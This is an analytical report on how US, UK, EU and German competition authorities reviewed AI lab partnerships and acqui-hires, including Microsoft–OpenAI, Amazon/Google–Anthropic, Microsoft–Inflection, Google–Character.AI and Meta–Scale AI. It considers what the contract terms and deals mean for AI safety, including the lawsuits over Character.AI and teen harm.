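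The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the staff report came out in January 2025. The staff did not assess whether anyone broke the law, and they explained that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies too. To protect commercial secrets, they blacked out some passages and attributed many terms to "at least one" partnership without naming it, so readers often cannot tell which lab a term binds. The companies have since changed some of the terms.

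### What each side gets

The staff took the figures below from press reports and company announcements up to January 2025. The investments add up to $24.3 billion.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Lab's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment that came with the last $4 billion invested |
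| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

In return for their investments, the cloud companies receive shares in the labs or rights to part of the labs' profits. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft's portion of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion at the time. The cloud companies also take a share of some revenue, reportedly including revenue from a lab's own API, which other businesses pay to use when building on its models. Some of the companies considered a full takeover of the lab possible, while others were less receptive.

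The contracts also give the cloud companies varying degrees of say in the labs' affairs. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives can advise the lab, and in at least one, the lab gives its partner advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024.

Some terms favour the partner over other cloud companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, for example. At least one contract has the effect of a parity clause, which obliges the lab to treat its partner's cloud as well as it treats its own service. According to the FTC staff, this lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there. One cloud company wrote that it had sought parity on features, prices, marketing and salespeople's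 pay, but that its core request was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers.

The labs get computing power at a discount. Google advertised about 56% off some AI chips to any customer who committed to three years, and some of the labs' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised discounts. FTC staff could not compare the labs' discounts with those that other large customers negotiate privately. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and in 2020 described it as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers.

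The cloud companies gain access to the labs' technology. In more than one partnership, this includes core technology such as models, source code or training methods, and in some cases the cloud company may test or commercialise it. At least one cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. At least one could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

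Employees pass on some of this knowledge when they work at the partner company. At least one partnership provides for exchanges in which employees may join a team at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about the technology.

The partners also design chips together. Anthropic works with Amazon on Trainium chips, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine and test its Maia chip. The cloud company learns what a very demanding customer needs, and the lab gets hardware that suits its models. At least one cloud company also wanted to make sure that a major lab did not train its models only on a competitor's chips.

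### How an investment returns as cloud revenue

Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI labs returns to them as payment for computing power. In September 2023 Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which equals the first $4 billion that Amazon invested. Amazon records these payments as revenue and keeps its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic also reportedly committed $3 billion or more to Google, more than the $2.55 billion that Google had invested.

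The FTC staff call this circular spending and suggest that the cloud companies may use it to limit their potential losses. Suppose that supplying $4 billion of cloud services costs a company $2.4 billion (an invented figure) in machines, electricity and staff. The company invests $4 billion, gets it back as revenue and spends $2.4 billion to earn it, so it has paid $2.4 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. If the lab fails, the company still has the machines. One cloud company wrote internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

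The cloud company saves less on its partner's shares when computing power is scarce. If other customers would have paid $4 billion for the machines it reserves for the partner, it gives up that income, and the shares cost it the full $4 billion. Amazon and Microsoft both said in 2024 that they could not meet all the demand for AI computing, so they may have saved less than the circular payments suggest.

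At least one cloud company has claimed publicly that its investments are separate from its cloud contracts and that different teams decide on them. The internal documents suggest otherwise. One company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnerships.

### The three competition concerns

The first of the staff's three "areas to watch" was access to computing power and talent. The staff feared that the partnerships could foreclose rival labs' access to computing power. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, and some AI developers waited months. This shows that small developers went without chips, but a worldwide shortage could explain that as well as the partnerships can. On talent, the staff only raised the question of whether the partnerships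 would concentrate scarce researchers in a few firms.

The staff also thought the partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change cloud companies. Some obstacles are contractual, such as spending commitments and exclusivity, and others are technical. Software that works directly with Amazon's chips will not run on Nvidia's, so a lab that changes chips has to rewrite it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

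The last concern was that cloud companies could use sensitive information about their partners to build competing products. They learn about their partners' finances, customers, methods and future computing needs. One cloud company wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it. All three also run model marketplaces, so they can see which models are popular, including models from labs they have not invested in.

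### Mentions of safety in the report and the order

The unredacted parts of the FTC staff report contain one substantive mention of safety. After Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a company spokesperson promised regular meetings to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". The report quotes this in a passage about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI and does not comment on the safety part.

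A few other passages touch on related topics, but none discusses whether a partnership makes AI more or less safe. The staff write that developers generally want models that are fast and give good answers "while reducing harm and errors". They describe fine-tuning, a later stage of training, as a way to bring models closer to human preferences. A footnote quotes Microsoft marketing that mentions "responsible AI content filtering". The staff also cite an Anthropic post about the security of advanced models, but only to support the point that models are valuable intellectual property.

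The five requests reproduced in Appendix A do not mention safety. The full FTC order defines senior management to include the chief security officer and whoever runs security strategy, but not a head of safety. The agency may still have received safety documents. For example, the request about product decisions would cover a memo about postponing a launch until testers had finished. The staff did not discuss any such memo in the readable text.

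The FTC could have asked about safety in its partnership study. Section 6(b) lets it ask about a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and its relations with other companies. The agency has used this power to study tobacco for decades, and in September 2025 used it to ask seven companies about the safety of their chatbots for children and teenagers. For the partnership study, the commissioners chose a narrow set of questions about competition, partly because they wanted answers quickly.

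### What the parity clause could mean for a staged release

The FTC staff drew no conclusions about safety, so any account of how these terms affect it is an inference. That inference is tentative because the FTC described the clauses but did not publish their full wording.

The parity clause has the most obvious connection with safety because it affects the order in which customers get a model. Labs often release a model in stages, since real users find problems that testers miss. A lab might finish a model on 1 March and want to offer it to 500 vetted customers of its own API for two weeks, then to all its API customers, and later through its partner's cloud. If the contract counts the first stage as a release, the lab has to launch on the partner's cloud at the same time. If the cloud company needs six weeks to get ready, the 500 customers wait until 12 April. The lab gains six weeks for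 its own tests but gets no evidence from early users during them, and it may then have to launch on two services at once.

The lab would have an easier time if the contract allowed small previews, or if the cloud company also agreed to start with vetted customers. The lab should also be able to delay the model for everyone, since the clause, as the staff describe it, does not require a release, and holding a model back from both services for three months treats them equally. The lab would still have to explain the delay to a partner that is losing revenue.

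The parity clause looks most troublesome when one service is safer than the other. A lab may be able to spot suspicious behaviour across accounts on its own API but see much less of what customers do through a cloud marketplace. It might want to offer a model with strong hacking abilities only through its API until the cloud company improves its monitoring. The clause would prevent this because it bars the lab from giving the cloud company a worse model than the lab's own customers get. A programme that offers a stronger model only to vetted security researchers through the API could conflict with the clause for the same reason.

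Parity could also improve safety if it covers features and those include safeguards, because businesses that use the model through the cloud would then get the same protection as the lab's own customers. The clause probably does little to stop a lab from delaying a model, but it could make a careful staged release harder.

### What access to model technology could mean

Wider access to a lab's technology may matter more than the timing of a launch. If a lab withholds a model because it is too dangerous, the public is safer only if nobody else releases it or something similar. A partner with commercial rights might release the model anyway, or use the lab's methods to build its own version. The risk depends on whether the rights cover unreleased models, which the FTC staff do not specify.

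Even without such rights, a cloud company that learns a lab's methods may become a stronger competitor in frontier AI. Competition authorities would usually welcome that, but people who worry about a race between labs would not, because one more company would have a reason to hurry.

The partnerships probably add less to the risk that someone steals a model's weights than to the risk that training methods leak. Every extra person with access to the weights gives a thief another way in, but the lab already trains and runs its models on the cloud company's machines. Training methods are harder to protect because an engineer who has worked at the lab can remember them, however secure the servers are.

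Shared access also has benefits. Engineers from another company may find flaws that the lab has missed, and the lab's engineers can teach their partner about safeguards. The FTC staff found that cloud companies could learn how the labs test and deploy their models, but did not say whether this included tests for dangerous abilities.

### What dependence on one supplier could mean

A lab that relies on one cloud company will find it hard to resist that company's demands. A cloud company that takes a share of the lab's revenue earns nothing from a model the lab holds back, and it could press for an early launch by delaying the supply of more chips. With advance notice of the lab's decisions, the company would know when to object. It could also use its position to insist on better security. Its shares in the lab give it a further reason to be careful, because an accident that ruined the lab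 would make them worthless. The FTC staff do not describe any case of a cloud company pressing a lab to be either more or less careful about safety.

Spending commitments put a different kind of pressure on a lab. If Anthropic paused its releases, it would still owe Amazon an average of $800 million a year under the 2023 contract, with less revenue to pay it. The pressure is weaker because labs can use the committed money for training as well as for serving customers, so they could presumably run safety tests with it.

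Switching costs would matter if a lab lost confidence in its supplier's security. OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud took well over a year even though OpenAI was a small company at the time, and a lab whose software is written for one company's chips might need longer. Anthropic, which has two cloud investors, should have had more choice than OpenAI, which had an exclusive provider. Jointly designed chips would tie a lab more closely to its partner, but the lab could use its role in the design to ask for better protection of its weights.

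There is also a case for having few suppliers. If a government wanted to confirm that a lab had stopped a dangerous training run, it would be easier to check with one or two cloud companies than with twenty. But with so few suppliers, a security failure at one could expose several labs.

### The commissioners' statements

All five commissioners voted to let the staff issue the report, according to the FTC. Lina Khan, then the chair, was less cautious than the staff and said such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of what they need and reveal sensitive information. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but dissented from the section on the three concerns. Each joined the other's statement.

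Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, valued the facts about the contracts, especially those from internal documents. But he thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and he advised readers to skip the report's section on concerns or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection has some force, since the staff themselves had written that the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their report.

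Ferguson also warned that rushing to regulate AI could strangle it or drive it to hostile countries, but he wanted the FTC to stop big technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. He did not discuss safety as a reason for or against either policy.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) proposed a question for future study that bears on safety. She noted that some cloud companies and labs had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI, and asked whether contracts between such companies might impose terms or design requirements that restrict free speech. The commitments presumably include those of July 2023, when all five companies in the study promised, among other things, to test their models before release. A contract that required a cloud company to keep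 a lab's content filters in place could therefore attract the FTC's attention as possible censorship, even if the lab wanted the filters for safety.

### What happened after the study

The FTC does not appear to have brought any case based on the study. Its closest related action is a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which began under Khan and continued after Ferguson became chair in 2025. The FTC sent Microsoft a long demand for information in late 2024, before it published the staff report. By then its staff had spent more than a year interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners, according to Fortune (2025), so the investigation had sources separate from the study.

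The Microsoft probe and the partnership study overlap. About a third of the FTC's questions to Microsoft concerned AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), and they reflected a worry that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. The partnership study reported that executives at one unnamed cloud company had agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they already had a partner. According to Holmes's *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*, FTC officials also asked Microsoft's rivals about its exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. In early 2026 the agency sent demands to at least half a dozen competitors, mostly about software licensing and bundling.

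Members of Congress have used the study more openly. In April 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden cited it in letters to Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The senators asked about computing power, talent and intellectual property, and said they worried about higher prices, fewer choices and less innovation.

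ChatGPT users have had little success so far in challenging one of the terms in court. They sued Microsoft, alleging that it had undermined OpenAI by requiring the company to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The FTC has moved on to other kinds of deal and other questions. In January 2026 Ferguson announced that it would investigate acqui-hires by big technology companies, according to a letter from Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal. By September it was reportedly also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

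## Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team

Inflection was a small American AI lab that made Pi, a chatbot designed as a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the lab's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and several of their colleagues, but it had actually hired almost the whole team. From December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated five deals between AI labs and big technology companies. According to the law firm Weil, this was the only one in which the CMA reached the question of harm to competition. That makes it the best British test of whether safety comes up when an authority studies an AI lab's products in detail.

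### What Microsoft got

Microsoft took on most of Inflection's 70 employees, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024). Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new consumer division, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the full text of its decision, contains the other terms, with the prices redacted.

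Microsoft paid for a licence to all of Inflection's technology for developing models and chatbots. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It gave Inflection more credit on easier terms, and agreed that some of the engineers it had hired would help Inflection during a transition. The deal was worth more than €400 million, according to *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), a press release from the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority.

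Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright. It already had its own assistant, Copilot, and had no use for Inflection's chatbot Pi, Pi's users or another brand. Inflection kept Pi, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

### When a team is an enterprise

The deal could count as a merger in the UK only if Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which the Enterprise Act defines as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". A company can sell bare assets, such as office equipment, without selling an enterprise. The Supreme Court explained the difference in a 2015 case about SeaFrance, a ferry company that had gone into liquidation. The buyer of an enterprise gets more than it could by buying equipment and hiring people separately on the open market, because those assets and people have already worked together.

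The CMA uses the term "economic continuity" when an activity carries on under new control, even if the old company still exists. For example, a restaurant owner who buys second-hand ovens and finds cooks through job adverts acquires only bare assets. If the owner instead takes on a rival's entire kitchen staff, along with its recipes, there is continuity because the new restaurant can serve much the same food the next evening.

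The CMA found that the Inflection team had continued at least its consumer work inside Microsoft. The team already shared projects, priorities and ways of working, so it could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA also reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly and loses its value without people who can improve it. Inflection still owned everything it had built, but its new staff needed help from the engineers who had left. In the CMA's view, the team and its know-how would have been enough on their own to count as an enterprise, and the licence reinforced that conclusion.

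Microsoft objected that it had only hired people. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, that no offer depended on colleagues accepting theirs, and that some people stayed or went elsewhere. It argued that such hiring was "an important aspect of a free and competitive labour market" and gave examples of AI teams that had moved between established companies and start-ups, some of which had grown into strong competitors. It also pointed out that Inflection still controlled Pi and could do what it liked with its own technology.

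The CMA agreed that companies compete for AI staff, and thought Microsoft's willingness to hire people individually was consistent with that. But Microsoft made its job offers only after it had the waiver from Inflection, and the vast majority of the team then moved, free to use what they knew. It made no difference that they signed new contracts instead of transferring under their old ones, because the core of the team still ended up at Microsoft.

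The waiver is probably the best answer to Microsoft's objection. An employer that hires staff in an open labour market pays the staff. Microsoft also paid the company they were leaving and its investors, which looks much more like a purchase.

Microsoft's argument is stronger against a broad version of the rule. Weil calls the decision a significant expansion of how the CMA uses its powers, and the law sets no minimum size for an enterprise, so it is hard to say when a group hire becomes a merger. Hiring five researchers who left a lab together over a safety dispute might conceivably count as one if they carried on a distinct activity at their new employer. Safety would suffer if that possibility made other labs reluctant to hire them. The risk seems small, though, because the deal would also have to meet a size test, and the CMA would have to find harm to competition before it could intervene.

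### Counting ChatGPT with Microsoft's products

Inflection's UK turnover was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test, which requires a combined share of at least 25% and some increase in share from the deal. The CMA measured UK visits to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024, using data from the web traffic firm SimilarWeb. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of the visits, with Inflection's Pi contributing 0–5 percentage points.

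Nearly all of that share belonged to ChatGPT. Copilot and Pi had at most 5% each, so without ChatGPT the total would have been 10% or less, too low to give the CMA jurisdiction on this measure. The CMA counted ChatGPT because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. The CMA was still investigating that partnership separately.

Microsoft complained that the data left out mobile apps, Copilot's use inside other software, and chatbots beyond the 14. The CMA thought the figures were good enough for this purpose, and the arithmetic supports that view at least for the missing chatbots. Even if the combined share was only 60%, they would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 together to bring it down to 25% (60 ÷ 240).

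Microsoft argued more convincingly that it had gained no share, since Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that the team now provided the same kind of service through Copilot, and that visits to Pi just before the deal were the best available measure of its strength. This reasoning is strained, because a share of supply normally describes a company's customers, and Pi's had not moved. The hybrid test introduced in 2025 would avoid the problem, although the CMA would still have to count ChatGPT for Microsoft's share to reach 33%.

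### The European and German reviews

The European Commission (2024) also regarded the deal as a merger, or "concentration" in EU law. It reasoned that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, while Inflection was moving into a different business. The deal fell below the EU thresholds, so in July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer it under Article 22, and seven did.

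All seven withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment of 3 September. On 18 September, a day before its deadline, the European Commission announced that it would take no decision. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, explained that the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and that the ACM did not yet have the power to review deals below them.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then examined the case. Until recently it had not thought that it could review such hirings, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025). On 29 November 2024 it announced that the hiring, together with the agreements on financing and technology, amounted to "a de facto takeover". The deal was worth more than €400 million, which met the transaction-value threshold in German law. But the target must also have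 substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so the Bundeskartellamt closed the case.

According to LexBlog, German law counts only a target's current activities in the country, and a proposal would also count possible or future ones. That change could matter for AI labs, since a lab may have a powerful model well before it has many customers in Germany.

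All three authorities agreed that Microsoft's deal was a merger, but only the CMA could examine its effects. The Commission and the Bundeskartellamt did not mention safety in their announcements, but neither had got as far as assessing any harm. The Commission had at least taken the view that the deal threatened to affect competition significantly, since that is one of the conditions for a referral under Article 22. The CMA, which also questioned competitors and potential customers, disagreed.

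### Why the CMA found no harm

The CMA considered whether Microsoft had removed a competitor in consumer chatbots or in foundation models. Both theories of harm were horizontal, and the CMA did not examine foreclosure. It used the conditions just before the deal as the counterfactual because nobody had argued for a different one.

Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK visits, far behind the ninth. Its visits barely grew between January and April 2024, while those of many competitors rose considerably. Microsoft's staff seldom mentioned Inflection in internal documents, although they regularly compared their products with those of other companies. Some documents from late 2022 to mid-2023, whose source the CMA withheld, describe Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), but later ones tend to stress the differences.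 Most competitors were not very familiar with Inflection's products. The CMA also thought these competitors could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them.

The CMA considered whether Inflection might have become a stronger competitor. It had to show only that the deal might weaken the competition to develop a new product, not that any such product would have succeeded. It still concluded that Inflection lacked a strong ability to innovate compared with its competitors and would probably have continued to struggle.

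Inflection's team could achieve far more with Microsoft's money, computing power and customers than it could alone, which may explain why Microsoft paid so much for a deal built around it. The CMA also acknowledged that Inflection had talented engineers and managers. Outsiders can't judge how badly the company was doing, because most of the evidence on that point is blacked out.

The theory about foundation models failed for similar reasons. Inflection had just begun to develop a service for businesses, based on the same model as Pi, and its website offered a waiting list. Potential customers told the CMA that the service offered nothing they couldn't get from a more established supplier.

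### Emotional intelligence as a product feature

Inflection's main selling point was Pi's emotional intelligence, or "EQ". The company wanted Pi to be a coach and confidant as well as a source of information. The CMA treated EQ as product differentiation, a feature that might lead some people to choose Pi over ChatGPT. It asked competitors how much EQ mattered and how good Inflection was at it. One competitor thought it very important for a chatbot to respond appropriately to users' emotional cues. Another expected EQ to matter for uses such as online therapy, but to remain a marginal advantage in ordinary chatbots. There was no objective way to measure EQ, and almost none of the competitors had a view on how Pi compared.

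These were sensible questions about competition. A reviewer concerned with safety would have asked, for example, whether Pi detects when a user is suicidal, how it responds, and whether people who confide in it every day become dependent on it. The reviewer would also have wanted to know who tested for these problems at Inflection, and whether those people would do the same work on Copilot.

Pi's small market share would have been less reassuring from a safety point of view, since an unpopular chatbot can still harm the people who rely on it. The CMA's finding that competitors could copy Pi's features might even have been a concern, because a warm manner is probably easier to copy than the testing needed to make it safe for someone in distress.

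### Mentions of safety in the decision

The CMA uses the word "safety" only twice in the published text, once in a list of ways to assess a model, along with response time and user experience, and once when reporting that some competitors saw EQ as one factor among several, such as "accuracy, price, speed, safety and security". It also mentions "introducing safeguards" as a step in turning a foundation model into a chatbot. The redacted passages may contain more, but the CMA's published reasoning does not rely on safety.

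The CMA described Inflection's staff as engineers, product designers, managers, recruiters and administrators, and did not mention the company's safety team or its public safety commitments. It discussed Pi's users mainly when considering jurisdiction. On 26 August 2024, nine days before the decision, Inflection announced that it would limit how many messages free users could send, to save computing power, and would let them export their data. Microsoft cited the announcement as evidence that Inflection still controlled Pi. The CMA noted that the export option might help people move their conversations to another chatbot, but it did not discuss how users might be affected now that Pi's developers had left.

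The CMA's case page invited comments on "any competition or public interest issues", so someone could have raised safety. The CMA could also have asked whether Inflection's safety work put pressure on other labs to improve theirs. It would almost certainly have found that it did not, since most competitors knew little about the company. AI safety is not one of the UK's public-interest grounds, so even a thorough review of Pi's safety would probably have ended in clearance.

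### What happened to Inflection's safety work

Inflection was one of the first seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, in July 2023. That October it set out its approach in *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023). Its safety team was independent of the product and technical teams, could delay a launch or scrap a feature, and monitored for misuse around the clock. The company had also worked with mental health professionals to test how its models handled sensitive conversations. It was building a team to study the psychological and social risks of AI companions, and promised to release research on the subject as it entered 2024.

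Less than five months after publishing this policy, Inflection lost almost all of its staff. Most of the safety team presumably left too, but the commitments stayed with Inflection. In May 2024, two months after the deal, Inflection signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed it to publishing a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes Inflection among the signatories that had not yet published one.

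Inflection's record on the White House commitments is also weak. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 points in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Inflection got 11 points, or 36.7%, against an average of about 53%, and it got none of the three points for protecting model weights. When MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, only Inflection did not reply.

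Only Inflection and Google received a point for empowering their safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave Inflection the point partly because its team could use "a full range of tools" against malicious users. Inflection had used the same phrase in its October 2023 policy, so they may have credited it in 2025 for a team that had mostly left the year before.

The people who left went to a company with a better public record. Microsoft had made the same White House and Seoul commitments as Inflection and had published a safety framework, and Wang and colleagues gave it a score of 73.3%. That score measures disclosure, so it can't show that Copilot was safer than Pi. Microsoft's commitments also didn't oblige it to carry out Inflection's research on companions or to give a safety team the same independence.

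The immediate effect on safety was probably small, because Pi had few users. But the deal left Inflection with its safety promises and Pi's users, and few of the staff who had worked on those promises or on Pi. The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so they would require little of Inflection if it stopped building such models. If Microsoft had bought the whole company, it would at least have been clear who was responsible for Pi.

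## Google and Character.AI, Meta and Scale AI

In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI through a deal much like Microsoft's with Inflection. The safety questions were more pressing because Character.AI had millions of users, many of them teenagers, and families have blamed its chatbots for suicides and other harm. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, several of Meta's rivals had to decide whether they could still trust Scale, which supplied them with training data and model tests.

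### What Google got from Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbot technology at Google before they founded Character.AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Their app let people chat with "Characters", companion bots made mostly by other users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue.

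For a reported $2.7 billion, Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language models and hired both founders and dozens of their colleagues. The company's investors were to sell their shares at a price that valued the business at $2.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025), so they, rather than the remaining company, presumably received much of the money. Google saw the return of Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, as the main reason to pay so much, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Calcalist.

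In May 2025 the press reported that the DOJ was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid merger review and whether the deal harmed competition. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the DOJ had not accused Google of anything. Google replied that "we have no ownership stake and they remain a separate company", Deccan Herald reported. The DOJ does not appear to have announced an outcome. It has published no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether its lawyers asked about the app's young users.

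Alexandros Kazimirov, writing in ProMarket, compares the deal with two others from 2024: Microsoft's with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, a lab that built AI agents. All three start-ups stopped developing their own language models after the deals and built only applications. Kazimirov thinks it is too hard to prove harm from any one of these deals alone, and suggests that authorities compare them using circumstantial evidence, such as how closely the two companies' products competed, how high the price was and whether the start-up dropped a product. By that method, Google's deal looks the most likely to have harmed competition and Amazon's the least. The method seems useful for choosing which deal to investigate first, but a court would still want proof of harm from the specific deal it was judging.

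### The lawsuits over harm to minors

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February, and Garcia alleged that his intimate conversations with the company's chatbots led to his death. Her lawyers said the app had few if any ways to protect him or alert an adult. They also said it misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

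Garcia's case against Google rested on what Google had done before the 2024 deal as well as on the deal itself. Her complaint alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, and that Google was a co-creator of the product because it had contributed money, staff and intellectual property to Character.AI. Google denied any part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including claims that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done any of this.

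No court decided the question. In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. They did not immediately disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

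Character.AI introduced its main safeguards for minors after its founders had left. Around the time of Garcia's lawsuit, it announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide-prevention line. It then gave teenagers a more restricted model and offered parents reports on their children's use. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations and began checking ages. The company made these changes under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so the Google deal probably had little to do with them. But they are evidence against the idea that the app became less safe after the founders left.

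### Who answers for the product

Character.AI's founders and Google could still be sued after the deal. Garcia sued all of them, and all of them settled. But her son died about five months before the deal, while the founders still ran the company. If a Character.AI chatbot harmed someone in 2025, the founders could argue that they had left and no longer controlled it.

Google could make a similar argument. Under US law, when one company buys all the shares of another, the acquired business still owes its debts and can still be sued. A buyer of assets usually leaves the debts with the seller, although courts make exceptions, for example where the sale was really a merger. In an acqui-hire the buyer takes even less, only some staff and a licence. To get money from the buyer, an injured user would probably have to prove either that the buyer contributed to the harm or that the deal was in substance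 a merger. Kazimirov suggests that antitrust authorities could borrow this "de facto merger" idea to review such deals.

Suing only the remaining company may recover little money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to court filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and that Disney had offered $20 million as the opening bid in an auction of its assets. That price would cover at most 40% of the debts, and anyone with a new injury claim would have to share the money with other creditors. The bid was less than 1% of what Google had reportedly paid two years earlier.

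It is unclear how much of this the deal caused. Character.AI was expensive to run and might have failed sooner without Google's money. But most of the value the founders created went to Google and the shareholders, while the users and most of the legal risk stayed with a company that could not support itself. A merger authority could have foreseen this, because whether a start-up can survive without its founders also affects competition.

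### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI pays gig workers to label data, for example by marking which of two chatbot answers is better, and labs train their models on the results. Its customers included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Scale also tested models and published rankings of them through its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, chose Scale as its first outside evaluator.

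In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, according to Fortune (2025). This is consistent with Scale's announced valuation of just over $29 billion (14.3 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 29.2). Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) gives the price as $15 billion and adds that the shares carry no voting rights. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, joined Meta with a small group of colleagues to work on "superintelligence", but kept a seat on Scale's board.

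*Meta's US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships* (Godoy) reports that Meta did not need clearance from the US antitrust agencies because its stake carried no votes. The agencies could still have investigated. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) points to two sections of the Clayton Act that can apply without a change of control, one on acquisitions and one on people who hold positions at competing companies, though the agencies have rarely used them in this way. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, thought the non-voting stake gave Meta "a lot of protection", according to Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation, but neither agency appears to have announced one.

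### What happened to Scale's independence

Scale's customers had to trust it with their plans. If Google ordered 50,000 rated answers about German tax law, anyone who read the instructions could guess what Google wanted its next model to do better. Scale said repeatedly that it remained independent and would protect customers' data, but Google had no easy way to check this, and Scale's former chief executive, who knew the business well, now worked for Meta, a competitor.

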